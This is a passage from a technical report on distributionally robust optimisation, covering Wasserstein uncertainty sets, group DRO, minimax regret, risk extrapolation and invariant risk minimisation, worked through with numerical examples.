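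The worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball also depends on where the examples lie. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that this isn't true of a divergence ball, where the risk depends only on the distribution of the losses. A Wasserstein ball therefore avoids the problem that Hu and colleagues found for classification, where ordinary error alone determined worst-case error. Suppose two classifiers make no mistakes on the training data, but every example is 0.1 from the first classifier's decision boundary and 1 from the second's. In a type-1 ball of radius 0.05, the adversary can push half of the examples across the first boundary but only 5% across the second. DRO therefore selects the second classifier, while ERM could select either.

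### A linear model and the link to regularisation

Consider a model that predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, with loss $|y-\theta x|$, and suppose that only $x$ can move. Moving $x$ by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\theta\delta$, so it raises the loss by at most $|\theta||\delta|$. Since the average move is at most $\rho$, the average loss rises by at most $\rho|\theta|$. The adversary achieves exactly this by moving every $x$ by $\rho$ in the direction that increases its error. Therefore

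$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_Q|y-\theta x| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\theta x_i|+\rho|\theta|.$$

With $\theta=2$ and a radius of $\rho=0.1$, the added term $\rho|\theta|$ is 0.2, so an average training loss of 0.5 becomes a worst-case risk of 0.7. The dual gives the same answer. If its penalty per unit of distance is below $|\theta|$, moving a point further can always add more loss than penalty, so the total is infinite. If the penalty is $|\theta|$ or higher, no move adds more loss than penalty, so every point keeps its ordinary loss. The dual uses the lowest such penalty, $|\theta|$, which adds $\rho|\theta|$ to the average loss.

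Suppose a flatter model with $\theta=0.5$ has an average training loss of 0.6. ERM rejects it, but its worst-case risk at radius 0.1 is 0.65, so DRO selects it.

The term $\rho|\theta|$ is a regularisation penalty, which programmers have long added to the training loss to discourage large coefficients and so reduce overfitting. Kuhn and colleagues show that, when there are several inputs, the distance measure determines the penalty. If distance means the largest change in any one input, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in LASSO. If it means Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. The equivalence also holds for logistic regression and support vector machines, as long as labels cannot change. For squared error and a type-2 ball, the worst-case risk is $(\text{RMSE} + \rho\|\theta\|_*)^2$, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error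 and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the penalty norm. For more general losses, *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) proves upper bounds with penalties on the derivatives of the loss.

These results explain why regularisation gives some robustness, but they also limit what we can expect of Wasserstein DRO. For these linear models, it selects a model that regularised training could also produce. Tuning the penalty on held-out training data in effect chooses a radius, but one suited to new data from the training environment. The penalty also depends only on the coefficients, the radius and the distance, so it provides no evidence about which inputs are likely to change in deployment.

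Moving inputs while keeping outcomes fixed differs from covariate shift. Suppose patients with a temperature of 38.0°C recover and those with 38.2°C do not. Swapping their temperatures changes each by only 0.2°C but reverses the relation between temperature and recovery. A Wasserstein ball therefore contains some Y|X-shifts even when outcomes cannot move.

A designer can also allow changed labels by including them in the distance between examples. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) defines this distance in a common way, as the distance between the two inputs plus a fixed amount $\kappa$ if the labels differ. With $\kappa=1$ and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can change up to 10% of the labels if it leaves the inputs unchanged. An infinite $\kappa$ keeps the labels fixed, as assumed above.

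### Adversarial training

In a type-∞ ball, every example can move by up to $\rho$, however far the others move. The worst case therefore splits into a separate problem for each example:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\;\ell(z_i+\delta_i).$$

If only the inputs move, this is the objective of adversarial training, which programmers use to protect image classifiers against barely noticeable changes that cause wrong answers. Each training step searches for a small change to each image that raises the loss, then updates the classifier on the altered images. As the table shows, such a ball omits the rare, distant events that a type-1 ball includes.

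In an image-classification experiment, Shafiee and colleagues first computed the worst-case distribution for a given robust classifier, and its images could deceive only an algorithm. They then computed the distribution that is hardest even for a classifier trained for it, and some of those images could also deceive people. An altered image keeps its original label in such a ball, so the set can include environments in which the label looks wrong to a human. Training against these environments may reduce accuracy without protecting against anything that happens in practice.

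### Setting the radius from the sample size

If the distribution doesn't change between training and deployment, the ball only has to allow for sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues show that, if extreme values are rare enough, a ball around $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions contains the true distribution with high confidence once its radius is of order $n^{-1/d}$, for $d$ above 2 and $p$ below $d/2$. When the ball contains the true distribution, every model's worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on that model's true risk.

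With 10,000 examples and ten dimensions, the radius is about 0.4, up to constants. Halving it takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much data. For images of 28 by 28 pixels (784 dimensions), the same formula gives a radius of 0.99 with 10,000 images and 0.98 with a million. The rate is essentially the best possible, because a finite set of points cannot closely fill a high-dimensional space.

A bound on the risk does not require the ball to contain the true distribution. The first section gave a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for linear models. This is enough because $\rho|\theta|$ only has to exceed the sampling error in the average loss, which shrinks at that rate in any number of dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that a radius of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ is enough for type-1 balls if the true distribution has a density and the loss varies smoothly with the model's parameters.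 For 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, this radius is about 0.015, again up to constants, instead of 0.4.

Another way to avoid the large radius is to keep only the mean and covariance of the sample. Kuhn and colleagues describe the set of all distributions whose mean and covariance are close to the sample's. Its radius can shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension, but the set is larger and, like Scarf's, includes implausible distributions.

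Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound how much worse the DRO model is than the best model available, for any uncertainty set that contains the true distribution. The DRO model's true risk is at most its worst-case risk, which is at most the best model's worst-case risk, because DRO minimises worst-case risk. The gap in true risk between the two models is therefore no larger than the gap between the best model's worst-case and true risks. This bound depends only on the best model, whereas bounds for ERM usually depend on how varied the whole class of models is. The set must still contain the true distribution, so Zeng and Lam focus on the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance that is less affected by high dimensions.

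All these radii cover only sampling error, since the proofs assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* uses a single ball to cover both sampling error and shift. By the triangle inequality, a ball around the sample contains the deployment distribution if its radius is at least the sampling distance plus the size of the shift. If the sampling distance is 0.4 and the scanner adds a shift of 0.3, a radius of 0.7 is enough. More data can reduce this radius to 0.3 but no further.

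The much smaller radii do not help with the scanner, because averages over the old images do not approach averages over the new ones. These radii rely on averages over the sample approaching averages over the true distribution, which is why they work even though the ball may not contain that distribution.

Checking the closeness assumption afterwards is also difficult. Kuhn and colleagues report that finding the Wasserstein distance between a continuous distribution and one concentrated on two points can be computationally intractable. We can compute the distance between two datasets, but the result includes sampling error. By the rate above, two samples of 10,000 from the same ten-dimensional distribution would be roughly 0.4 apart, up to constants, so a measured distance of that size would not show that the distribution had changed.

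### Why the choice of distance matters

The designer also has to choose how to measure the distance between two data points, and an unsuitable choice can make absurd changes count as smaller than common ones. In an invented example, images have 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A new scanner changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.1, which moves each image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Closing the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, so that it looks like a 9, might change six pixels from 0 to 1, a distance of about 2.4. A type-∞ ball of radius 2.5 would then include the altered image, still labelled as a 4, but exclude the new scanner's images.

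If distance means the largest change in any one pixel, the ranking reverses, because the scanner's change is 0.1 and the closed gap is 1. But moving the whole digit sideways by one pixel can also give a distance of 1, though people would barely notice it. Distances between the features that a network computes may rank such changes better, but they depend on which changes have little effect on those features after training. The report later covers tests of whether robustness to artificial image changes carries over to natural ones.

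Tables of data have a similar problem. If we record age in years and income in dollars, a plain distance treats a change of one year as equal to a change of one dollar. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) allows Mahalanobis-type costs, which account for each variable's scale and the correlations between variables. Shafiee and colleagues explain that a designer can also forbid a move by giving it an infinite cost, or make a region of the data improbable throughout the set by giving moves into it a high cost. These costs can build outside knowledge into the set, provided that someone has that knowledge.

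A larger Wasserstein distance does not always mean a harder environment. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, trained forecasting models on Californian electricity records from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on other years and regions. They found that all methods did better where the Wasserstein shift was smaller, but the fuller results in Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, fit that pattern only loosely. On Queensland's records, the ordinary model had a mean squared error of 0.0946 for 2023, at a distance of 0.20, but 0.0696 for 2021, at a distance of 0.31. British records from 2024, at a distance of 0.04, were harder than Californian records from 2021, at 0.12. A ball wide enough to include a harmless change may therefore also contain many harmful changes that never happen,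 and these can determine which model is chosen.

### Reshaping the set

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 respond by changing the shape of the set. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026), for example, replaces the single limit on transport with a list of limits that every distribution in the set must satisfy. The other designs below use the loss, held-out data, a generative model or an assumption about how much of the data will change.

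**Trainable transport costs.** An ordinary ball limits movement equally in all directions, although only some directions raise the loss. In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) train the transport cost along with the decision. Among sets that contain the true distribution with the same probability, they look for the one with the lowest worst-case risk. For an investor, this raises the transport cost of moves towards low returns, so the set contains fewer distributions with heavy losses.

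To keep the true distribution inside the set, Ohnemus and colleagues repeatedly resample the data and require most of the resampled datasets to stay within the radius. In simulated portfolio problems with three assets, the method reduced both the worst-case loss and the loss under the true distribution on average, and it helped more when samples were small. Without the resampling condition, the set could shrink until it excluded the true distribution. They have no proof that resampling gives the promised coverage. The method also assumes that sampling is the only source of error. If returns fall after a change in the economy, the set may have excluded that change because it was harmful, and resampling past returns would not reveal this.

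*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts with a model that predicts a whole distribution of outcomes, such as the number of power cuts after a storm. The method uses held-out data to check how often outcomes fall below each percentile of the forecast. If outcomes exceed the forecast's 90th percentile 30% of the time, the method moves the value at the forecast's 70th percentile up to the old 90th percentile, and it makes similar corrections at other percentiles. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the ball, which changes both the ball's centre and its measure of distance.

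The theory assumes a single bounded numerical outcome, some continuity conditions, and independent held-out examples from the population the method is meant to serve. The radius needed to contain the true distribution then falls to zero as data accumulate, even if the original model has the wrong form. Refitting such a model can leave an error that more data won't remove. In simulations and a study of power outages, Zhou and colleagues found that the method had lower regret (extra loss compared with the best decision) than ordinary Wasserstein DRO. The method measures and corrects for the shift between training and deployment only if the held-out data come from deployment. With held-out data from the training environment, it corrects only the model's errors there.

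**Generative sets.** The 2026 paper by Wen and Yang defines the set through a generative model, such as a diffusion model, that learns to produce new data resembling its training data. The set contains every distribution that the generator can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a budget. The generator learns to produce data on which the forecasting model does badly, with a penalty for exceeding the budget. The forecasting model then trains on those data, and the two steps repeat.

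The budget limits the KL divergence from the training distribution to the generated one, the reverse of the direction used for KL balls. The generated distribution can therefore include data never seen in training, but it must give some probability to everything in the training distribution. The set therefore excludes any deployment in which a group of training cases never appears. The method also assumes that the generator can come close to every possible test distribution. Any remaining Wasserstein gap adds an error equal to the gap times the maximum rate at which the loss can change.

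On fourteen test sets from California, Texas, Queensland and Britain, the method's average squared error was 0.0163, against 0.0288 for a KL ball, 0.0342 for a Wasserstein ball and 0.0450 for ordinary training. Adding diffusion-generated examples to the training data, without looking for a worst case, reduced the error to 0.0271, which is more than half of the method's improvement over ordinary training. The method helped on these shifts, but Wen and Yang did not test whether the fourteen distributions were inside the set.

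**Contamination sets.** Instead of limiting distance, we can assume that most deployment cases come from the training distribution and a share $\varepsilon$ could be anything. The worst-case risk is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{average loss}+\varepsilon\times\text{largest possible loss}.$$

If the average loss is 0.5, the largest loss is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.85. But many losses have no upper limit, which makes the worst-case risk infinite for every model. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* by learning a bounded region that contains most of the training distribution with high confidence. The contamination in the robust objective must stay inside this region, and a separate term bounds the risk from cases outside it. This bound requires that the tail of the deployment losses is not too heavy, which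 we cannot check from training data.

A contamination set covers a few very unusual cases more easily than a small change to every case. If the hospital's new scanner slightly alters every image, none of the deployment images come from the old distribution, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 1. A Wasserstein ball with a modest radius covers the same change.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict house prices in the eastern half of California and tested it on the westernmost fifth. Its mean absolute error was about \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for a Wasserstein ball, \$127,000 for ERM and \$130,000 for CVaR. They also added contamination to group DRO for classifying online comments from fixed word features. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.6% on the worst of sixteen groups and from 77.0% to 82.8% on average. ERM had an average accuracy of 89.1% but only 2.2% on the worst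 group.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of contaminated cases cannot be identified from training data. For the house prices, they chose $\varepsilon$ by holding out blocks of the eastern region in turn. This works only to the extent that the differences between eastern blocks resemble the difference between east and west.

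## Theory: sets made from several observed environments

Data from five hospitals show some of the ways patients and records can differ. A designer can build the uncertainty set from these differences instead of choosing a distance and a radius. The closeness assumption then holds if the next hospital differs from the five in the ways they differ from each other.

### Mixtures of groups

Group DRO sorts the training data into $m$ labelled groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

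$$\mathcal{F}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g=1\right\}.$$

The risk of a mixture of groups is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, which cannot exceed the largest group risk. The worst case is therefore a single group, and the objective becomes $\min_\theta\max_g R_g(\theta)$. If a model has risks of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30 in three groups, its risk on any mixture of them is at most 0.30.

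Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define groups so that some of them break a misleading pattern the designer knows about. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. These 56 images have about 1% of the weight in ERM's average loss, but they determine the whole group DRO objective when the model does worst on them. Group DRO needs the group labels only during training.

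This set allows large changes in a few directions. A chi-square ball would need a radius of about 42 to include a population consisting only of waterbirds on land, and it would then also include a population consisting only of any other set of 56 images. Group DRO excludes these arbitrary populations by giving all members of a group the same weight, as the grouped method of Hu and colleagues does, but it doesn't limit how much the groups' shares can change.

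The closeness assumption is that deployment data are a mixture of the groups. The set therefore excludes photographs of waterbirds in a desert. It also excludes data from a sixth hospital, unless its patients resemble a mixture of patients from the other five.

### Training with changing weights

Sagawa and colleagues train the model and the group weights together:

1. Give each group a starting weight, for example $1/m$.
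2. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the model has a loss of 2 on an example from group 2. Group 2's weight rises to 0.61, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.45 and 0.55. As long as the model does worse on group 2, that group's weight keeps rising and the model learns more from that group's examples.

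An earlier algorithm, used for language models, picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that if the group weights are updated gradually instead, the excess worst-case risk shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of groups. Training with gradual updates takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

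The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. A large network can also fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so ERM and group DRO have both reached their minimum and the group weights no longer matter. The network may still do badly on new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stop training early or penalise large parameters, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points over ERM on three tasks.

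Another correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group because small groups are easier to overfit. Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, the correction adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. These corrections address sampling error within the known groups, so they do not extend the set to new groups.

### Baselines and regret

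If one hospital's records contain many typing errors, every model has a high risk there. Group DRO may concentrate on that hospital even though no model can do much better. A baseline $r_e$ for each environment can correct for this:

$$\min_\theta\max_e\left[R_e(\theta)-r_e\right].$$

Setting every baseline to zero gives ordinary DRO. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) mentions the variance of the outcome as another choice, which rewards a model for the variation it explains in each environment. If the baseline is the lowest risk any available model achieves in the environment, the model's risk minus the baseline is its regret.

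Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use an example to show that risk and regret can lead to different choices. The outcome is always 0.1 in environment 1, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in environment 2. The designer must choose between two constant predictions, and the loss is squared error.

| Prediction | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
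|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because environment 2 has the higher risk for both predictions and 0.6 is slightly better there. But most of the risk in environment 2 is noise that no prediction can remove. The prediction 0.3 is close to the best choice in environment 2 and much better than 0.6 in environment 1, so it has the lower worst-case regret.

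Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO arguably chooses better. Model A has a risk of 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. Model B has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has risks of 0.51 and 0.4. DRO selects model C, but minimising regret selects model B, because its largest regret is 0.5 and model C's is 0.51. Model B's risk is only 0.01 lower than model C's in environment 1, and it is 0.5 higher in environment 2. Regret favours model B because the baseline in environment 1 comes from model A, which is useless in environment 2.

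*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains that, with squared error, if the true relation of outcome to input is the same everywhere, minimising the worst regret minimises the worst distance from the true function, after allowing for how close any available model can get. Regret can also be easier to estimate. With squared error and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the excess regret shrinks as $1/n$ for $n$ examples, while the excess worst-case risk of DRO cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

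The drawback is that the designer has to estimate the lowest possible risk in every group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this by keeping a separate model for each group during training. The estimate may be poor for a group as small as the 56 waterbirds.

Replacing risk with regret, which subtracts each environment's minimum risk, does not enlarge the set. The minimum risk on a mixture is at least the average of the groups' separate minimum risks, so regret on a mixture is at most the average of the groups' regrets, and the worst case is again a single group. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) aims to cover more than the observed groups by treating them as examples from a larger family of possible groups. It then matters whether the observed groups represent that family well.

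### A pattern that every training environment shares

The worst case over several environments can favour a model that fails badly in the next one. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

We can think of $X_1$ as exposure to a poison, $Y$ as the severity of the illness and $X_2$ as a blood test that measures the illness. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$.

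The rule $Y=X_1$ uses only the cause, and its mean squared errors are 10 and 20. The blood test is far more accurate because its own noise has variance 1. The best rule for a given environment is $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$ with $b=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which gives errors of 10/11 (about 0.91) and 20/21 (about 0.95). DRO produces a single rule for both environments, which is the best rule for the noisier one.

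| Rule | Error at variance 10 | Error at variance 20 | Error if $X_2$ is always 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y=X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 10 or 20, as before |
| $Y=\frac{1}{21}X_1+\frac{20}{21}X_2$ | 0.93 | 0.95 | About 900 billion |

The last column describes a faulty machine that reports one million for every patient. The second rule's error has no upper limit, since we can replace one million with any larger number. Baselines do not help, because the second rule has a lower risk in both training environments, and subtracting the same number from both rules' risks does not change which is lower.

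Arjovsky and colleagues describe robust learning as generalising across interpolations of the training environments. In this example, the second rule also copes with much more noise than the training environments contained. At a variance of 100, its error is 1.13, compared with 100 for $Y=X_1$. The rule fails when the machine no longer responds to the illness, a change that neither training environment contains.

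Their Proposition 2 explains why DRO cannot find the causal rule here. The worst-case problem asks for the smallest number $M$ such that $R_e(\theta)-r_e\le M$ in every training environment. If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet the usual regularity conditions of optimisation theory (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions), there are non-negative weights $\lambda_e$ for which the solution satisfies

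$$\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R_e(\theta)=0.$$

The solution is therefore a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. The baselines are constants, so they disappear from the gradient, although they can affect the weights. In the example, any weighted average behaves like a single environment with a variance between 10 and 20, so $b$ lies between 0.91 and 0.95, far from zero.

A stationary point need not be a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses and suitable sets, the DRO solution minimises the average loss under some weighting of the data. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1. Group DRO with neural networks can therefore achieve a lower worst-case loss than training with fixed weights. But it still uses only the risks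 in the observed groups, so it does not penalise a pattern that lowers the risk in all of them.

### Extrapolating the risks

Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extends the set beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. The weights still add up to one, but each can be as low as a chosen minimum $\lambda_{\min}$. For $m$ environments, the objective is

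$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_e\lambda_e R_e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e(\theta).$$

Suppose a model has risks of 0.2 and 0.3 in two environments, and the minimum weight is $-1$. The worst weights are $-1$ and 2, so the extrapolated risk is $-0.2+0.6=0.4$. This extrapolation assumes that the change from the first environment to the second could happen again, by the same amount and in the same direction. A second model has a risk of 0.32 in both environments, so its extrapolated risk is also 0.32. REx selects the second model, while ERM and group DRO select the first.

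Sometimes the extrapolated distribution describes a possible population. If 30% of patients are elderly in one hospital and 40% in another, weights of $-1$ and 2 give 50%. But if the shares are 10% and 70%, the same weights give 130% elderly patients and $-30\%$ others, so optimising the objective may protect against an impossible population.

A lower minimum weight puts more pressure on the model to have equal risks everywhere. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to penalise the variance of the risks directly:

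$$\min_\theta\;\sum_e R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\right).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM when the environments are of equal size. In the comparison above, the model with equal risks has a total risk of 0.64 and zero variance, while the other model has a total risk of 0.50 and a variance of 0.0025. The model with equal risks therefore has the lower penalised objective once $\beta$ exceeds 56. Both versions may make the risks more similar simply by increasing the risk in the easiest environment.

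REx can make a model rely more on causes. In a variant of the blood-test example, the noise in $Y$ always has a variance of 1, while the noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 0.5 in one environment and 1 in the other. DRO chooses $b=0.5$. With a minimum weight of $-1$, the extrapolated risk equals the risk under an $X_2$ noise variance of 1.5, and $b$ falls to 0.4. With a minimum weight of $-18$, that variance is 10 and $b$ falls to 0.09. The model relies less on the blood test because the test is less reliable in one training environment than in the other.

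In the original example, REx chooses the wrong rule, because the causal rule's risks of 10 and 20 extrapolate to 30, while the DRO rule's extrapolate to 0.98. The causal rule's risks are unequal because the illness is harder to predict in one environment, and REx does not distinguish this from a fault in the model. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that REx performs poorly when noise differs between environments.

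Their main theorem for linear systems excludes such cases. It assumes that the data include all the causes of the outcome, that the environments come from interventions on the inputs, and that the outcome is equally hard to predict for every input. Under these assumptions, a model with exactly equal risks across environments has the causal coefficients if the environments include three different interventions on each input. Three are enough because a wrong model's risk is a quadratic function of the value at which the intervention fixes the input, so it can't be the same at three different values. With 100 inputs, the theorem requires 300 interventions.

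### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' own solution, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), puts a condition on the model's features instead of combining the risks. The model has two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that extracts features from the input and a final predictor $w$ that uses them. IRM looks for features on which the same final predictor is best in every training environment:

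$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

In the blood-test example, the best coefficient for $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for $X_2$ alone is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other. IRM rejects $X_2$ because of this small difference, even though $X_2$ predicts much better than $X_1$ in both environments.

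The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it very hard to satisfy with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ fixed at 1 and penalises any environment in which changing $w$ would reduce the risk:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right].$$

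Only two linear rules in the example have zero penalty in both environments. These are $Y=X_1$ and the rule that always predicts zero, which has errors of 20 and 40. IRMv1 therefore approaches the causal rule, $Y=X_1$, when $\lambda$ is large enough.

IRM also has a worst-case interpretation. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, assume that some stable features have the same relation to the outcome, with the same amount of noise, in every environment. The best predictor from these features then has the same squared error everywhere. If the other features add no information in at least one environment, no model can do better there, so no model has a lower worst-case risk. The set can include environments very far from the training data, because IRM replaces the assumption of closeness with the assumption that the relation between the stable features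 and the outcome does not change. It allows the blood-test machine to fail in any way, but it offers no protection if the poison starts to affect people differently.

### Where invariance fails

The designer observes only a few environments, and a relation that is stable across them may change in the next one. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study classification with two kinds of hidden features. Invariant features have a fixed relation to the label. Environmental features, such as the background of a photograph, have an average that depends on both the label and the environment. When the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right classifier only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

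With fewer environments, some combination of environmental features can look invariant by accident. Suppose there are two environmental features with equal noise, and their averages for the positive class are $(2, 1)$ in one environment and $(1, 2)$ in another. Their sum averages 3 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both and satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. In a third environment with averages $(-1,-2)$, the sum averages $-3$ and the classifier reverses the labels. In general, each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and a solution exists as long as there are no more independent equations than environmental features. Adding this combination to the invariant features also reduces the training risk, so IRM selects the flawed classifier over the right one.

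More environments do not solve the problem so easily for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and all the features everywhere else. In high dimensions, this model has a tiny IRM penalty and is almost indistinguishable on training data from a model that uses only the invariant features everywhere. But in an environment far enough away, it behaves like an ERM model on nearly all inputs, and it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to related methods that penalise differences in risk, including REx. The result shows that the objective does not rule out such a model, but not that training usually finds one. Training environments that roughly cover the possible ones can prevent this failure,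 but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or DRO should then do just as well.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, find a different fault, which affects the practical form of IRM. In their simplest example, the outcome is $+1$ or $-1$ and there are two noisy copies of it. Copy 1 is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Copy 2 is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Half the squared error in the test environment is 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical form with a very large penalty.

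The practical form does worse than ERM because its penalty measures only whether multiplying all predictions by one number would improve them. When both copies are $+1$, its model predicts 0.96, but the average outcome in the first training environment is 0.95. When copy 1 is $+1$ and copy 2 is $-1$, it predicts 0.29, but the average outcome is 0.38. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel in the penalty. They also cancel in the second environment, although the correct predictions there are different. Adding more environments in which copy 2 is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the result.

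The ideal form of IRM can also fail. Kamath and colleagues describe environments with two invariant predictors, one with a constant risk of 0.47 and the other with a risk that varies across environments. If the second has the lower risk in all the training environments, IRM chooses it, even though its risk can rise to nearly 0.50 in other environments.

Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in training carries over to new environments. If the environments vary continuously with some underlying quantity, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern of change can differ outside the range they cover. If inputs and outcomes take finitely many values and the distributions vary analytically, which means that their behaviour over any small range determines their behaviour everywhere, almost any two environments are enough for the ideal form. The training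 environments therefore don't always have to cover the new ones, but when they don't, we need an assumption about how environments vary that the training data cannot confirm outside their own range.

### Replies and repairs

Ahuja and colleagues defend IRM by separating the cases in which it should help. Under pure covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If the inputs include effects of the outcome, or share hidden causes with it, ERM can remain biased even with unlimited data. They prove that, for linear and polynomial systems, IRM can get close to the invariant solution with a number of training environments that grows as $n^p$, for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$. Ten inputs and a quadratic relation therefore need on the order of 100 environments. Kamath and colleagues also point out that Rosenfeld's non-linear construction relies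 on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise each one.

Some later methods change the penalty. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, argue that a hidden cause shared by the inputs and the outcome violates the conditions that IRM and REx rely on. They require the gradients of the risk to be similar across environments rather than zero. In a simulation with true coefficients of 0 and 1, ERM estimated 0.91 and $-1.02$, IRM 0.75 and $-0.76$, and REx 0.14 and 0.62. Matching the gradients gave 0.01 and 0.95.

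Bellot and van der Schaar connect this penalty to DRO by proving that it helps bound the worst-case risk over combinations of environments with negative weights, as in REx. When changes are moderate, a model that uses correlations with the hidden cause may predict better than one that uses the true causal coefficients, so their method allows a compromise between the causal solution and ERM. The method protects against a change in the hidden cause only if the training environments differ in the direction of that change.

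Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show that a low training loss is enough to make the IRMv1 penalty small. If the training risks sum to at most $\delta$ and the gradient with respect to $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, the penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$. A large network that fits its training data can therefore have a small penalty while relying on misleading features, much as it can make the group DRO objective close to zero.

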